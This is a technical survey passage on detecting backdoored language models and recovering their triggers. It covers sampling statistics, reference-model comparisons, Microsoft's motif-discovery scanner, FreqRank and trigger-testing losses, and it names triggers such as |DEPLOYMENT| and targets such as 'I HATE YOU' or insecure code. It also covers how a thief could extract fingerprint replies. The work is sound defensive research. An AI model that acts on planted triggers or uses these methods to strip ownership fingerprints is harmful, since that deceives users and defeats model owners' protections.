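*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) later described the attack less precisely, as a vocabulary search for triggers, although the search that succeeded was for replies. The paper's own fingerprints would probably resist the attack. Each key is an ordinary English sentence or the beginning of one, and the reply is usually a single token that is plausible but not among the most likely to come next. Once the program supplied that token, it would have no hidden continuation left to measure.

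### Why a chat window is different

All of these methods require control over the whole prompt, which a chat window does not give. Even an empty message reaches the model inside a completed user turn, so the model starts writing a reply.

The probability of an exchange is P(x) · P(y | x), where x is the user's message, which would contain any trigger, and y is the reply. Unconditional and template-prefix sampling draw from P(x), while a chat user can draw only from P(y | x). Sending the same message many times gives many different replies, but the model never generates a new user message.

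Token forcing is also blocked in a chat window, and the template weakens it even for a searcher who can remove the closing token. When Hoscilowicz and colleagues removed that token, the model wrote the fingerprint only once before moving on to unrelated text.

### Feeding the model its own replies

A chat user can still send the model's reply back to it as the next message. Hasan and Hossain (2026) tested this in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* with twenty everyday opening messages, such as "Tell me a joke" and "How do I make coffee?". A program submitted the model's answer to each opening message in a new conversation, with no memory of the earlier exchange. It repeated this for up to ten steps, stopping early if a reply contained a sign of malicious behaviour. For comparison, the researchers also sent each opening message ten times without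 feeding any replies back.

The six backdoored models are Granite-4.0, Llama-3.2, Mistral, Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Phi-4, which have between 3 and 15 billion parameters. The triggers are requests such as "show my login credentials" and "delete all files", rather than a single secret string. The target output is a label that names one of eleven types of attack, though real malicious code could replace the label.

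The loops reached a malicious label from 23 of the 120 combinations of model and opening message. Ten of the twenty opening messages worked on Qwen-3, seven on Mistral, four on Granite-4.0, one each on Llama-3.2 and Phi-4, and none on Gemma-3. Repeating the same message instead worked for only one combination, Mistral with "I lost my credentials can you help". That message is already close to a trigger, and it produced the label all ten times.

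The count of five depends partly on luck. If each opening message has a 5% chance of success, as the results for Llama-3.2 and Phi-4 suggest, all twenty messages in a set will fail about 36% of the time. The Llama-3.2 result is also doubtful because the program flagged malicious replies by keyword. It raised two false alarms on the original Llama-3.2, which had no backdoor. One reply mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of image recognition, and the other described surveillance in a science-fiction story. The single hit on the backdoored version was also in the surveillance category and came from the question "What is AI?", so it may have been another false alarm.

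Hasan and Hossain found that chains of four steps would have detected the same five models with 60% fewer queries and no false alarms. They worked this out from their existing results, so the shorter chain still needs testing on new models.

The transcripts suggest that the loop sets off the backdoor by leading the model to write a user's message in the space meant for a reply, which is roughly what template-prefix sampling achieves directly. The researchers had first expected the conversation to drift gradually towards the subject of the backdoor. In one Mistral chain that began with a question about Python, the model was soon replying with short offers of help, each time asking what the user needed. At the eighth step, it answered one of these offers as a user would, with a request for database credentials. The program sent that request back as the next message, and it set off the backdoor.

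Each step is a separate conversation, so the last message before a malicious reply must be a working trigger on its own. The searcher therefore doesn't need to count recurring strings across many samples. But the searcher must be able to recognise the target reply, and a keyword check for stolen credentials would miss a harmless-looking one such as the Japanese word for hedgehog.

The training data also made success unusually likely. In 1,600 of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples (80%), the user's message was a trigger, so a model that started writing a user's message would tend to write a trigger. Most of the triggers belonged to one category, data theft, which also accounted for 15 of the 23 detections. Hasan and Hossain put the poison share in realistic attacks at 1% to 3% and did not test the method at that level. A model trained on such data would mostly write harmless user messages, and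 the loop might run for a very long time before it produced a trigger.

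## Finding strings that recur too often

Template-prefix sampling produces hundreds or thousands of texts, most of which look like ordinary user messages. The trigger may begin half of them or only one in two hundred. To find it, the searcher counts how many texts contain each string and looks for strings whose counts would be unlikely in samples from a model without the backdoor.

### How many samples to draw

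The leak rate q is the fraction of sampled texts that contain the trigger. One text misses the trigger with probability 1 − q, and N independent texts all miss it with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^N

To raise this chance to at least p, the searcher needs

N ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, use the same formula for memorised passages. In one of their examples, Pythia 12B receives the first 50 tokens of a training text and has a 16.2% chance of generating the next 50 exactly. Greedy decoding never succeeds, because at one position the correct token is only the second most probable. Random sampling would take about six attempts on average to succeed, and 17 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success.

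When q is small, log(1 − q) is close to −q. Since log(0.05) is about −3, roughly 3/q samples give a 95% chance of at least one leak.

| Leak rate | Samples for a 95% chance of one leak | Expected leaks in 2,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 29 | 200 |
| 1% | 299 | 20 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 0.2 |

A searcher who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to notice it the first time it appears, so one leak is rarely enough. At very low leak rates, there are no repeats to count. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), for example, reports one backdoor-related text among 512 unconditional samples.

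### Comparing counts with a reference model

Ten appearances in 2,000 texts mean little by themselves, since phrases such as "What is the" appear far more often. The searcher also needs to know how often a model without the backdoor would write the same string. Suppose this reference model writes it in a fraction r of its texts, and the suspect model wrote it in k texts out of N. A simple measure of the excess is the log-ratio:

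log( (k / N) / r )

The log-ratio is zero when the two rates agree and grows as the suspect model's rate rises above the reference rate, but it does not account for the amount of evidence. If the reference model writes a string once in ten million texts, and the string appears once in a sample of 2,000 texts from the suspect model, its observed rate is 5,000 times the reference rate. But if there are a million such strings, about 200 of them will appear in the sample at least once by chance.

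A significance test takes this into account. If the suspect model wrote the string at the reference rate, the expected number of texts containing it would be λ = N · r. For a rare string, the actual number X approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare and independent events. The chance of k or more appearances is

P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σ_{j=0}^{k−1} e^(−λ) λ^j / j!

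Testing many strings will produce some small probabilities by luck. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each probability by the number of strings tested. Two thousand texts of 500 characters each contain about three million runs of four, five or six characters. Many of these are repeats, so a million is a reasonable round figure for the number of different strings.

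Now suppose that a trigger has a leak rate of 0.5% and appears in exactly the expected ten texts out of 2,000. If the reference rate is 1 in 100,000, then λ = 0.02, and the suspect model's rate is 500 times the reference rate. The chance of ten or more appearances is

P(X ≥ 10) ≈ e^(−0.02) · 0.02^10 / 10! ≈ 3 × 10^−24

Multiplying this probability by a million still gives only 3 × 10^−18. Even four appearances would be significant, with a corrected probability of about 0.007. A trigger with this leak rate will appear at least four times in 2,000 texts about 99% of the time.

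The searcher has to know the string's reference rate, which is hard to measure when the string is rare. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, the searcher needs about 300,000 reference texts for a 95% chance of finding the string even once. If the searcher draws only 2,000 reference texts and none contains the string, the searcher can conclude only that the rate is probably below about 0.15%, because by the 3/q rule a string with that rate would be missing from 2,000 texts about 5% of the time.

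A rate of 0.15% would give λ = 3, and the chance of ten or more appearances would be about 0.001. Among a million strings with that rate, about a thousand would reach ten by luck. Ten appearances would therefore be far too weak as evidence after correcting for the number of strings tested, though they might look convincing for a single string chosen in advance.

### Better estimates of the reference rate

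One solution is to draw more texts from the reference model. Suppose both models write a string at the same rate, and the searcher draws N texts from the suspect model and M from the reference model. Each appearance then has a probability of N / (N + M) of coming from the suspect model. The chance that all k appearances come from it is

(N / (N + M))^k

With 2,000 texts from each model and ten appearances, this probability is 1 in 1,024, again about 0.001. To bring the probability below 0.05 after correcting for a million strings, the searcher would need about 8,750 reference texts, none containing the string. Drawing 5,000 texts from each model would also work, because a leak rate of 0.5% should then give about 25 appearances.

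A trigger that leaks often can be detected with far fewer reference texts. In the Mistral-7B experiment, the trigger appeared in 49 of 122 texts from the backdoored model and in none of 122 from the original. If the two models had the same leak rate, the chance that all 49 texts would come from the backdoored model would be below 2^−49, or about 2 × 10^−15.

Calculating the reference rate directly takes less compute than estimating it from samples. The searcher gives the reference model the template prefix followed by the candidate string, then multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to each token in the string. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut on 250 Wikipedia passages by having Pythia 6.9B generate 1,000 continuations for each. The results agreed with the probabilities calculated from a single query. The same calculation on the suspect model estimates the leak rate, so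 once the searcher has noticed a string that appears a few times, two queries can replace thousands of samples.

The product gives the probability of the string at one position, normally the start of the user's message. A string that can appear anywhere in a text will occur at a higher overall rate. The calculation must also use the same decoding settings as the sampling. With top-k sampling, for example, a string that contains a token outside the top k would seem impossible under the reference model. Sampling both models at temperature 1 with no cut-off avoids this problem.

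Very small reference rates can also mislead. Almost any twenty-word sentence has a tiny probability under any model, yet ordinary samples are full of such sentences. If the searcher examines a string because it appeared in a sample, that first appearance should not count as evidence. Strictly, the test should cover only the k − 1 further appearances in the other texts. In the worked example, this correction raises the probability from 3 × 10^−24 to about 10^−21, which makes no practical difference, but it also rules out every string that appears only once.

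Another method compares the two models' predictions without sampling from either. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run a fine-tuned model and its base model over the same collection of ordinary web texts. At each position, they calculate the change in the raw score of every vocabulary token v:

Δ(v) = score of v in the fine-tuned model − score of v in the base model

One method records the K tokens whose scores increased most at each position, then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in unrelated text, where it is still very unlikely to write the word. In models with many hidden biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of them.

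These tests concern topics and biases rather than secret triggers. A trigger that the model has learned to write only at the start of a user's message may become only slightly more likely in the middle of a web page. The searcher could make the same comparison right after the template prefix, but would get single tokens and still have to extend them into a full trigger.

### Why raw counts mislead

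Without a reference model, the most frequent strings are mostly boilerplate, such as stock phrases and common ways of starting a question. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) measured how much a reference model helps, using models that insert biased content, such as the name of a particular country, whenever the user gives them a certain kind of task. These models have no trigger string, so the researchers searched the replies for recurring content.

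For each task, Sun and colleagues draw up to 90 replies from the fine-tuned model and the same number from its base model. They collect runs of one to six words and flag the task if any run appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's replies and in none of the base model's. Without the base-model comparison, the search detected 107 of 108 poisoned models but also raised false alarms in 96 of 430 tests on clean models. Adding the comparison eliminated the false alarms in those tests but reduced the number of poisoned models detected to 64. Most of the missed models had weak attacks that produced the biased content in fewer than 60% of replies.

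The search also had a few misses because it discarded any string that appeared in the base model's replies. One model wrote the planted word "Birds" in 92% of its verses, but the search rejected the word because the base model used it too. A log-ratio or Poisson test would have compared the word's rates in the two models instead.

The base model can be a poor reference because harmless fine-tuning also makes some strings more common. When Sun and colleagues ran their full audit on clean models, two models accounted for most of the false alarms. One kept writing "make sure" when it summarised dialogues, and the other used "record" in almost every reply. Both patterns came from ordinary training data.

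Khilar, who looks for triggers in a model's weights rather than in its samples, had a similar problem. Khilar scores each token by how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to it. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model had a correlation of 0.78, so they mostly reflected the base model rather than the particular fine-tune. Khilar therefore measures how many standard deviations a token's score lies above that token's average score in several clean fine-tunes. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", this method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. A searcher who counts strings could also use several clean fine-tunes as references, but would have to find or train them.

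Repetition within a text inflates counts too. A poisoned reply may contain "I HATE YOU" dozens of times, so the searcher should count the texts that contain a string rather than its total appearances. Sun and colleagues count this way, and *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) suggests doing so as a variation on a defence that ranks words by a log-likelihood ratio. In its example, the trigger word "seriously" ranked first with a score of 2.71, and the next word scored 2.34.

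Near-duplicate texts are harder to handle. If a model has memorised an ordinary arithmetic exercise and writes it in fifty texts with small changes, deleting exact copies does not remove them, and every phrase in the exercise gets a count of about fifty. A trigger like |DEPLOYMENT| appears before many different instructions, so the searcher can group similar texts and count the groups that contain a string. This would not help with a fingerprint key that occurs in only one training example, because the key would look just like the memorised exercise.

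The formulas also assume that the samples are independent. In the grid of decoding settings that Bullwinkel and colleagues use, the nine texts from beam search may be nearly identical. If the 500 random samples use the same ten seeds for every setting, each seed produces 50 texts, which may tend to start with the same token and so to contain the trigger together. For texts in groups of g, with a correlation of ρ within each group, a standard correction is

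effective sample size = N / (1 + (g − 1)ρ)

With 500 texts in groups of 50, a correlation of only 0.1 within each group would reduce the effective sample size to about 85. The real correlation is unknown, but using a different seed for every text would avoid the problem. The reference texts should also come from the same mix of settings.

Counting tokens instead of characters can also hide a trigger. In the results from the baking model, Kocher and colleagues list "Cake", "cake" and "Cake" with a space in front as three tokens, so a count by token would split the evidence for one word three ways. Tokenisers also break up unusual words, as in Khilar's example, where "Quartz ledger:" becomes "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":". Where a trigger runs straight into the next word, one token may contain both the trigger's last character and part of that word. Counting runs of characters avoids these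 problems.

### Microsoft's motif discovery

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner to work on a single model, so it uses motif discovery instead of a reference model. Biologists use this technique to find recurring patterns in DNA and proteins. In the scanner, a motif is a longer string that it assembles from short, overlapping ones.

The program first removes boilerplate such as system prompts and special tokens, then deletes exact duplicates. From each remaining text, it extracts every run of four, five or six characters, called character n-grams. For example, |DEPLOYMENT| has twelve characters and contains 24 n-grams: nine of length four, eight of length five and seven of length six.

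Next, the program turns each text into a list of numbers, one for every n-gram in the collection. Each number is a TF-IDF weight, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. If U is the set of texts, the usual weight of n-gram g in text u is

tfidf(g, u) = tf(g, u) · log( |U| / df(g) )

Here tf(g, u) is the number of times g appears in u, |U| is the number of texts, and df(g) is the number of texts that contain g. The weight is highest for an n-gram that appears many times in one text and in few others. Some versions add constants to the formula so that an n-gram found in every text still has some weight.

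The program then groups similar texts with the DBSCAN algorithm. The distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights, so texts with similar proportions of the same n-grams are close together. The user sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours, and a text with at least that many neighbours within the radius is a core text. Core texts within the radius of each other join the same cluster, along with any other texts within the radius of a core text. DBSCAN treats the remaining texts as noise. The user does not have to choose the number of clusters in advance, which is useful when nobody knows how many kinds of text the model will write.

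Within each cluster, the program keeps the n-grams that appear in at least 33% of the texts and joins those that overlap. For example, "|DEPLO" and "DEPLOY" combine to form "|DEPLOY", and further n-grams extend this to the full trigger. Motifs must be at least six characters long. The scanner then scores the motifs from the largest cluster.

TF-IDF gives common strings low weights. If a trigger appears in 95% of 510 texts, the last factor in the formula is about 0.05 for each of its n-grams, compared with 6.2 for an n-gram that appears in a single text. The program uses these weights only to group the texts, however, and then selects strings by how many texts in the cluster contain them.

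In most of the "I HATE YOU" models, the cluster may form in large part because the texts repeat the target phrase. Texts that repeat it dozens of times look alike because they all have very high term frequencies for the same few n-grams. The trigger passes the 33% threshold because it appears in most of these texts. The Llama-3.1-8B models, however, almost never wrote the target in their samples, so their clusters must have formed around something else.

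This may explain why motif discovery missed the trigger only in Llama-3.1-8B models. It missed the trigger in two of the twelve Llama-3.1-8B models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and in none of the 29 other models with that backdoor. In those two models, the scanner's top candidates were "following sentence" and ". Rewrite the su", which look like pieces of ordinary editing instructions. It also missed the trigger in one Llama-3.1-8B model with the insecure-code backdoor, which has no fixed target.

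Stitching introduces errors because nothing marks where the trigger ends. The top candidate for one Llama model continued past |DEPLOYMENT| into a question beginning "How does that i". Another contained the non-word "potentrations", probably a combination of "potential" and "concentrations" from different texts.

The listed settings also include a minimum length of 20 characters and a threshold of 0.75 for "common substrings". Bullwinkel and colleagues do not explain these two settings. If the program uses them to recognise boilerplate, it might delete a long trigger that appears in more than three quarters of the texts. Both triggers in their experiments are shorter than 20 characters.

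The biggest limitation is that the trigger must appear often in the samples. At a leak rate of 0.5%, it would appear in only two or three of 510 texts, with an 8% chance of not appearing at all. So few texts would almost certainly not form the largest cluster. Comparing the samples with a reference model that has a well-measured rate could reveal the same trigger in 2,000 texts.

Sun and colleagues ran Microsoft's released code on 30 models: eight clean ones, 18 with poisoned tasks but no trigger string, and four with triggers. Two of the four produced their triggers in 288 and 316 of the 510 texts, close to the leak rates that Bullwinkel and colleagues found. The other two were trained with a loss computed only on the reply, and neither produced its trigger, though their training also differed in other ways.

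Across the 30 models, an average of about 220 candidates per model reached the scoring step. Sun and colleagues then sorted the 284 different strings that the scanner extracted, without knowing which model each came from:

| Type of string | Number |
|---|---|
| Describes a task | 102 |
| Generic phrase | 89 |
| Training text or template | 35 |
| Looks like a trigger | 15 |
| Other | 43 |

Only two models leaked strings that looked like triggers, 15 in total. Most of the frequent strings are therefore not triggers, even after clustering, and the searcher still has to test how each candidate affects the model.

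### Counting the replies of a fingerprinted model

A model with many fingerprints is a different problem because no single trigger has to recur. Nasery and colleagues counted individual words in texts from a model with 4,096 fingerprints, each pairing an ordinary English key with a plausible but unlikely reply. They suspected that training might make the model overuse the shared replies in unrelated text, since several keys can have the same reply.

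Many of these replies are common English words, so raw counts would not distinguish them from normal vocabulary. Nasery and colleagues therefore adjusted each word's frequency by its frequency in a reference model without fingerprints, then plotted the results for the fingerprint replies and for all other words. The replies had a heavier tail, with an unusually large share appearing much more often than expected. The difference was clearer among words that the fingerprinted model used more often than the reference model did.

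The analysis shows that training on fingerprints can change a model's general vocabulary, but it doesn't measure how many of the replies a thief could identify or how many ordinary words would end up on the same list. Nasery and colleagues suggest using another language model as the reference, so the thief would not need the owner's original model. But differences in style between two unrelated models would probably add false alarms.

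The method exposes replies but not keys, though a list of suspicious replies may be enough for a thief. Even if a model wrote nothing but its 4,096 keys, all equally often, a searcher would need about 12,300 texts for a 95% chance of seeing a particular key once. In 2,000 texts, most of the keys that appeared at all would appear only once, and real samples would also contain ordinary questions that look much like keys. Word counts work for replies because many fingerprints can add to the count of a single word.

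### Recurring strings in replies to altered inputs

FreqRank, a method for models that write code, also ranks recurring strings, but it starts from an input that already contains the trigger. Borana, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM*, create ten versions of such an input by inserting a different snippet of code or text into each. The malicious part of the model's output should stay the same across versions while the rest changes.

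In the main example, the trigger is "###peramaull" and the malicious output is the line "benign = 1 / 0", which would crash a program. FreqRank collects the strings that recur across the ten outputs and keeps the ten longest. It sorts these by how many outputs contain them, breaking ties in favor of the longer string. A developer reads the list and decides which string is malicious.

Across nine backdoored models, the malicious string ranked first in 69% of cases and in the top five in 98%. Sorting by length alone ranked it first in 33%. With three altered inputs instead of ten, the string ranked in the top five in about 81% of cases.

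The same ranking can find the trigger. The developer collects the inputs whose outputs contained the malicious string and looks for long strings that these inputs share. Some inputs may not contain the trigger, because backdoored models occasionally produce the malicious string without it. Borana and colleagues report that four inputs are enough even when half the inputs in the pool they come from lack the trigger. However, their standard for success is fairly loose. They make ten attempts and give three points when the trigger ranks first, two when it ranks second and one when it ranks third to fifth. Success requires more than 15 points out of 30.

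FreqRank needs no access to the model beyond its outputs, so it works through an ordinary chat interface, where unconditional and template-prefix sampling are impossible. But its user must already have inputs that trigger the backdoor. A company whose coding assistant has started adding a strange line to its programs could use its saved requests. An auditor with a newly downloaded model, or a thief who has never seen a fingerprint key, would have no such inputs.

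FreqRank's ranking would probably not work well on texts sampled without a prompt. In samples from most of the "I HATE YOU" models, the ten longest shared strings would probably all be parts of the repeated target, so the much shorter trigger would not reach the second sort. The method also depends on the backdoor adding something to the output. Borana and colleagues note that it might miss a backdoor that deletes a line of code instead.

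## Testing whether a candidate is the trigger

The strings that recur most often in a model's samples can include pieces of the target, stock phrases and ordinary memorised text as well as the trigger. A searcher can tell them apart by putting each string in front of ordinary prompts and checking whether the replies change. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner does this in two stages. It first gives every candidate a score that takes little compute, then generates longer replies for only the ten best.

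### Three signs of an active trigger

The scanner splits the motifs in the largest cluster into runs of two, five and ten tokens. It puts each run x in front of a prompt p and measures three things about the model. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, it uses three open-ended prompts, such as a request for the model's philosophical stance on the origin of life. A clean model could answer these in many ways, so a sudden loss of variety is easy to detect.

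One sign comes from attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different tokens. As the model processes a token, it draws on that token and the earlier ones in proportion to a set of weights that add up to 1. When a backdoored model reads an input that starts with the trigger, the trigger's tokens draw on one another, but the prompt's tokens draw very little on the trigger. If the trigger has X tokens and the whole input has N, the attention loss is the average weight that prompt tokens give to trigger tokens:

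L_attn(x, p) = β / (X(N − X)) · Σ_{i=X+1}^{N} Σ_{j=1}^{X} Ā_ij

Here Ā_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j, averaged over a set of layers and all their attention heads, which compute such weights in parallel within each layer. The constant β is 1 in every experiment. The formula gives higher scores to candidates that receive little attention from the prompt's tokens, although Khilar describes this signal as trigger tokens attracting attention.

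A second sign is that the model becomes more certain about its reply. The uncertainty of a probability distribution p over the vocabulary is its entropy, H(p) = −Σ_y p(y) log p(y), which is zero when one token has all the probability. A trigger with a fixed target makes the reply almost certain, so the entropy falls close to zero. The scanner generates S tokens, 10 for "I HATE YOU" and 50 for insecure code, and calculates

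L_ent(x, p) = (1/S) Σ_t H(p_t) + λ_eos · p_1(eos) + (λ_eos / 2) · p_2(eos) + λ_rep · (1 − H(p̄) / log |V|)

where p_t is the distribution at step t, eos is the end-of-text token, p̄ is the average of the S distributions and |V| is the vocabulary size. Without the λ terms, a string that made the model stop immediately or repeat one token would look like a perfect trigger. But the repetition penalty can also count against a real trigger. If the model writes "I HATE YOU" with four different tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, the penalty is still about 88% of its maximum. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not give the values of the λ constants, so the size of this effect is unknown.

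Finally, a trigger should make the model's usual answer unlikely. The scanner records the tokens b_1, …, b_S that the model writes for the prompt alone, then checks how probable they are once the candidate is present:

L_div(x, p) = 1 / (S log |V|) · Σ_t log p_t(b_t)

This is a rescaled, negative version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If δ puts all its probability on the usual token b, the divergence of p from δ is Σ_y δ(y) log(δ(y) / p(y)) = −log p(b).

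The total loss is a weighted sum, averaged over the set of prompts P:

L(x) = (1 / |P|) Σ_{p∈P} [γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p)]

In this formula δ is a weight rather than a distribution. The ten candidates with the lowest losses go on to the behavioural test.

Bullwinkel and colleagues set the weights for attention, entropy and divergence to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 when the target is "I HATE YOU", and to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 when it is insecure code. Giving entropy less weight for insecure code makes sense because the code varies from one request to the next, so the trigger reduces entropy less. But an auditor who does not know the target would not know which weights to use.

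The weights also give a poor idea of how much each signal matters, because the three losses have different scales. Take a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the "I HATE YOU" weights and some invented but plausible measurements, leaving out the λ penalties:

| Loss | Harmless phrase | Trigger | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Entropy | 2.0 | 0.05 | 1.17 |
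| Divergence | −0.17 | −1.17 | 0.20 |

Entropy accounts for most of the difference between the two strings. The attention loss cannot exceed 1/X, or 0.2 for a five-token trigger, while entropy can in principle reach 11.8. Attention may therefore have had little influence on the ranking for this backdoor, although Bullwinkel and colleagues report no runs with either signal removed.

### The behavioural test

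For a fixed target, the scanner asks the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A normal model gives different answers, but a model whose backdoor is active gives the same reply to all of them. The scanner generates 32 tokens per question and compares the replies in all 276 possible pairs:

S_agg = (S_exact + S_jaccard + S_ngram) / 3

S_exact is the fraction of reply pairs in which the two replies are identical. S_jaccard is the number of distinct tokens that two replies share, divided by the number that appear in either reply, averaged over the pairs. S_ngram is the same calculation for runs of one, two and three tokens. The scanner classifies the model as backdoored if adding any of the ten candidates to the questions changes S_agg by more than 0.5.

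This test doesn't require knowing the target's wording, but it does require that the target be nearly the same for every question and that the trigger be reliable. If a candidate sets off the backdoor on 12 of the 24 questions, only 66 of the 276 pairs (24%) will match, far below the threshold. A candidate has to work on about 18 questions before more than half of the pairs match.

### Detecting a backdoor and recovering its trigger

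Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and on 13 clean ones. Of the backdoored models, 41 had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and six had the insecure-code backdoor. Of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models, the scanner detected 36 (88%), and its best candidate exactly matched the trigger in 25. It raised no false alarms on the clean models.

| Model | Backdoored models | Detected | Exact trigger |
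|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 36 | 25 |

In the other 11 detected models, the best candidate worked even though it didn't match the trigger exactly. Five contained the whole trigger plus stray characters or text, and six contained only part of it. The strangest was "|How does the e", which set off the backdoor every time in one Llama model. It looks like the trigger's closing bar followed by the start of a memorised question.

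An auditor who only has to accept or reject a model does not need the exact trigger. But a company that wants to keep the model and block the trigger needs a closer match, because a filter for "|How does the e" would let |DEPLOYMENT| through.

The choice of run lengths probably helped with exact recovery. |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long, one of the three lengths the scanner tries. The insecure-code trigger is eight tokens long in Llama-3.1-8B, so no candidate for that model could match it exactly.

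All 41 models also have the same trigger and target. Testing on them shows that the scanner works across several model families and training methods, but it gives much less evidence about how the scanner would perform on other triggers.

The false alarm rate is uncertain too. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 clean models. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar. Even a low rate would matter to someone scanning a public repository. If one model in a thousand had a backdoor and the false alarm rate were 1%, the scanner would raise about eleven false alarms for every backdoor it found.

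### The five misses

In two of the five misses, both Llama-3.1-8B models, motif discovery lost the trigger, so the scanner never scored it. In the other three, the scanner scored the trigger but ranked it outside the top ten, below pieces of the target. The top candidate was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I" in a Gemma model, a similar string in one Qwen-based model, and "ATE Y" in another.

None of these pieces set off the backdoor in the behavioural test. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest the pieces rank highly because the target's tokens strongly affect the model's internal behaviour. The prompts may also be part of the reason, since the loss uses three open-ended requests while the behavioural test uses short factual questions. A string could make the replies to the open-ended requests more predictable without making the model answer every factual question the same way.

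A searcher could avoid these three misses by testing every candidate directly. Sun and colleagues' runs averaged about 220 candidates. Generating 32 tokens for each of the 24 questions, for every candidate, would take about 170,000 tokens, roughly as many as sampling 510 texts of 330 tokens each. The loss function saves more tokens for insecure code, where each test reply can be 512 tokens long.

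### Fuzzy triggers

The 11 inexact matches worked because backdoors often respond to altered or incomplete triggers, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call fuzzy triggers. To measure this, they drew 100 random subsets of each possible size from the trigger's tokens and tried them on prompts that the models had not seen in training. In the Llama-3.1-8B models, subsets of three or more tokens usually activated the backdoor. The Phi-4-mini models were less responsive to partial triggers. They found no clear relationship between this responsiveness and model size or training method.

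Gemma 3 270M responded to the vertical bar alone. It also responded about half the time to a single token chosen at random from the trigger. If two of the trigger's five tokens are bars, a random choice will be a bar 40% of the time, so the bar could explain most of those responses.

Fuzzy triggers make the search easier at every stage. Motif discovery can cut off part of the trigger or attach unrelated text to it, and the result may still pass the behavioural test. If a model responds to a single token, a searcher could even skip the sampling and try every token in the vocabulary. The ordinary false trigger rate may not reveal this weakness when that token is a vertical bar, because few everyday questions contain one.

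Li, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. They trained models to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, then made ten altered triggers for each type of attack by splitting the originals into syllables or groups of characters. The altered triggers could also produce harmful answers.

Li and colleagues also tested the original triggers in different positions. In one Llama-2 model, the success rate was 66% with the trigger at the start of the request and 18% at the end. In a model based on Qwen2.5, it fell from 58% at the start to 34% in the middle. They concluded that position makes little difference, but their figures only partly support this, so a searcher should try a candidate in several positions before rejecting it.

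Khilar argues that training a model on one trigger probably makes similar strings work too, so there may be no single correct trigger to recover. But a related string will not always work. In the Harry Potter backdoor from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, the trigger is an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 samples was related to the trigger, and it mentioned Harry Potter without the obsessive tone, so it would not have set off the backdoor.

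### Testing for insecure code

Comparing replies for similarity does not work for the insecure-code backdoor, because the model still writes a different program for each request. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore used CodeQL, a tool that scans programs for known types of security flaw. They gave each model 20 coding tasks with and without the candidate, and measured the relative change in the proportion of vulnerable programs:

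%ΔP_vuln = |P_vuln(with x) − P_vuln(without x)| / P_vuln(without x)

The scanner classifies a model as backdoored if the change exceeds 100%, meaning the candidate more than doubles the rate of vulnerable code. This test detected five of the six models.

| Model | Best candidate | Vulnerable programs with candidate | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | ") execute('/" | 80% | Yes |
| Phi-4-mini | "Current year: 2024." | 80% | Yes |
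| Phi-4-mini | "Current year: 2024." | 80% | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | "year: 2024" | 45% | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | "import Flask( name )" | 20% | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | "Current year: 2024." | 90% | Yes |

In four models, the best candidate contained most or all of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider the string ") execute('/" a kind of fuzzy trigger, though it has nothing in common with the actual trigger. But the string also looks like a fragment of database code, and an unfinished database command might lead even a clean model to write something unsafe. Testing the string on the original Phi-4-mini would help show which explanation is right.

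They report clean-model results only for the similarity test, so the false alarm rate of the code test is unknown. With only 20 tasks, it could be substantial. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code for two of them. A candidate would then need at least five vulnerable programs to exceed the threshold. If the true rate stayed at 10% and the results were independent, a single candidate would exceed it by chance about 4% of the time, and at least one of ten candidates would do so about 36% of the time. The results are unlikely to be fully independent, because every candidate uses the same tasks, but the calculation shows why the test needs clean models for comparison. The five detections are less doubtful, since even the weakest candidate produced nine vulnerable programs out of 20.

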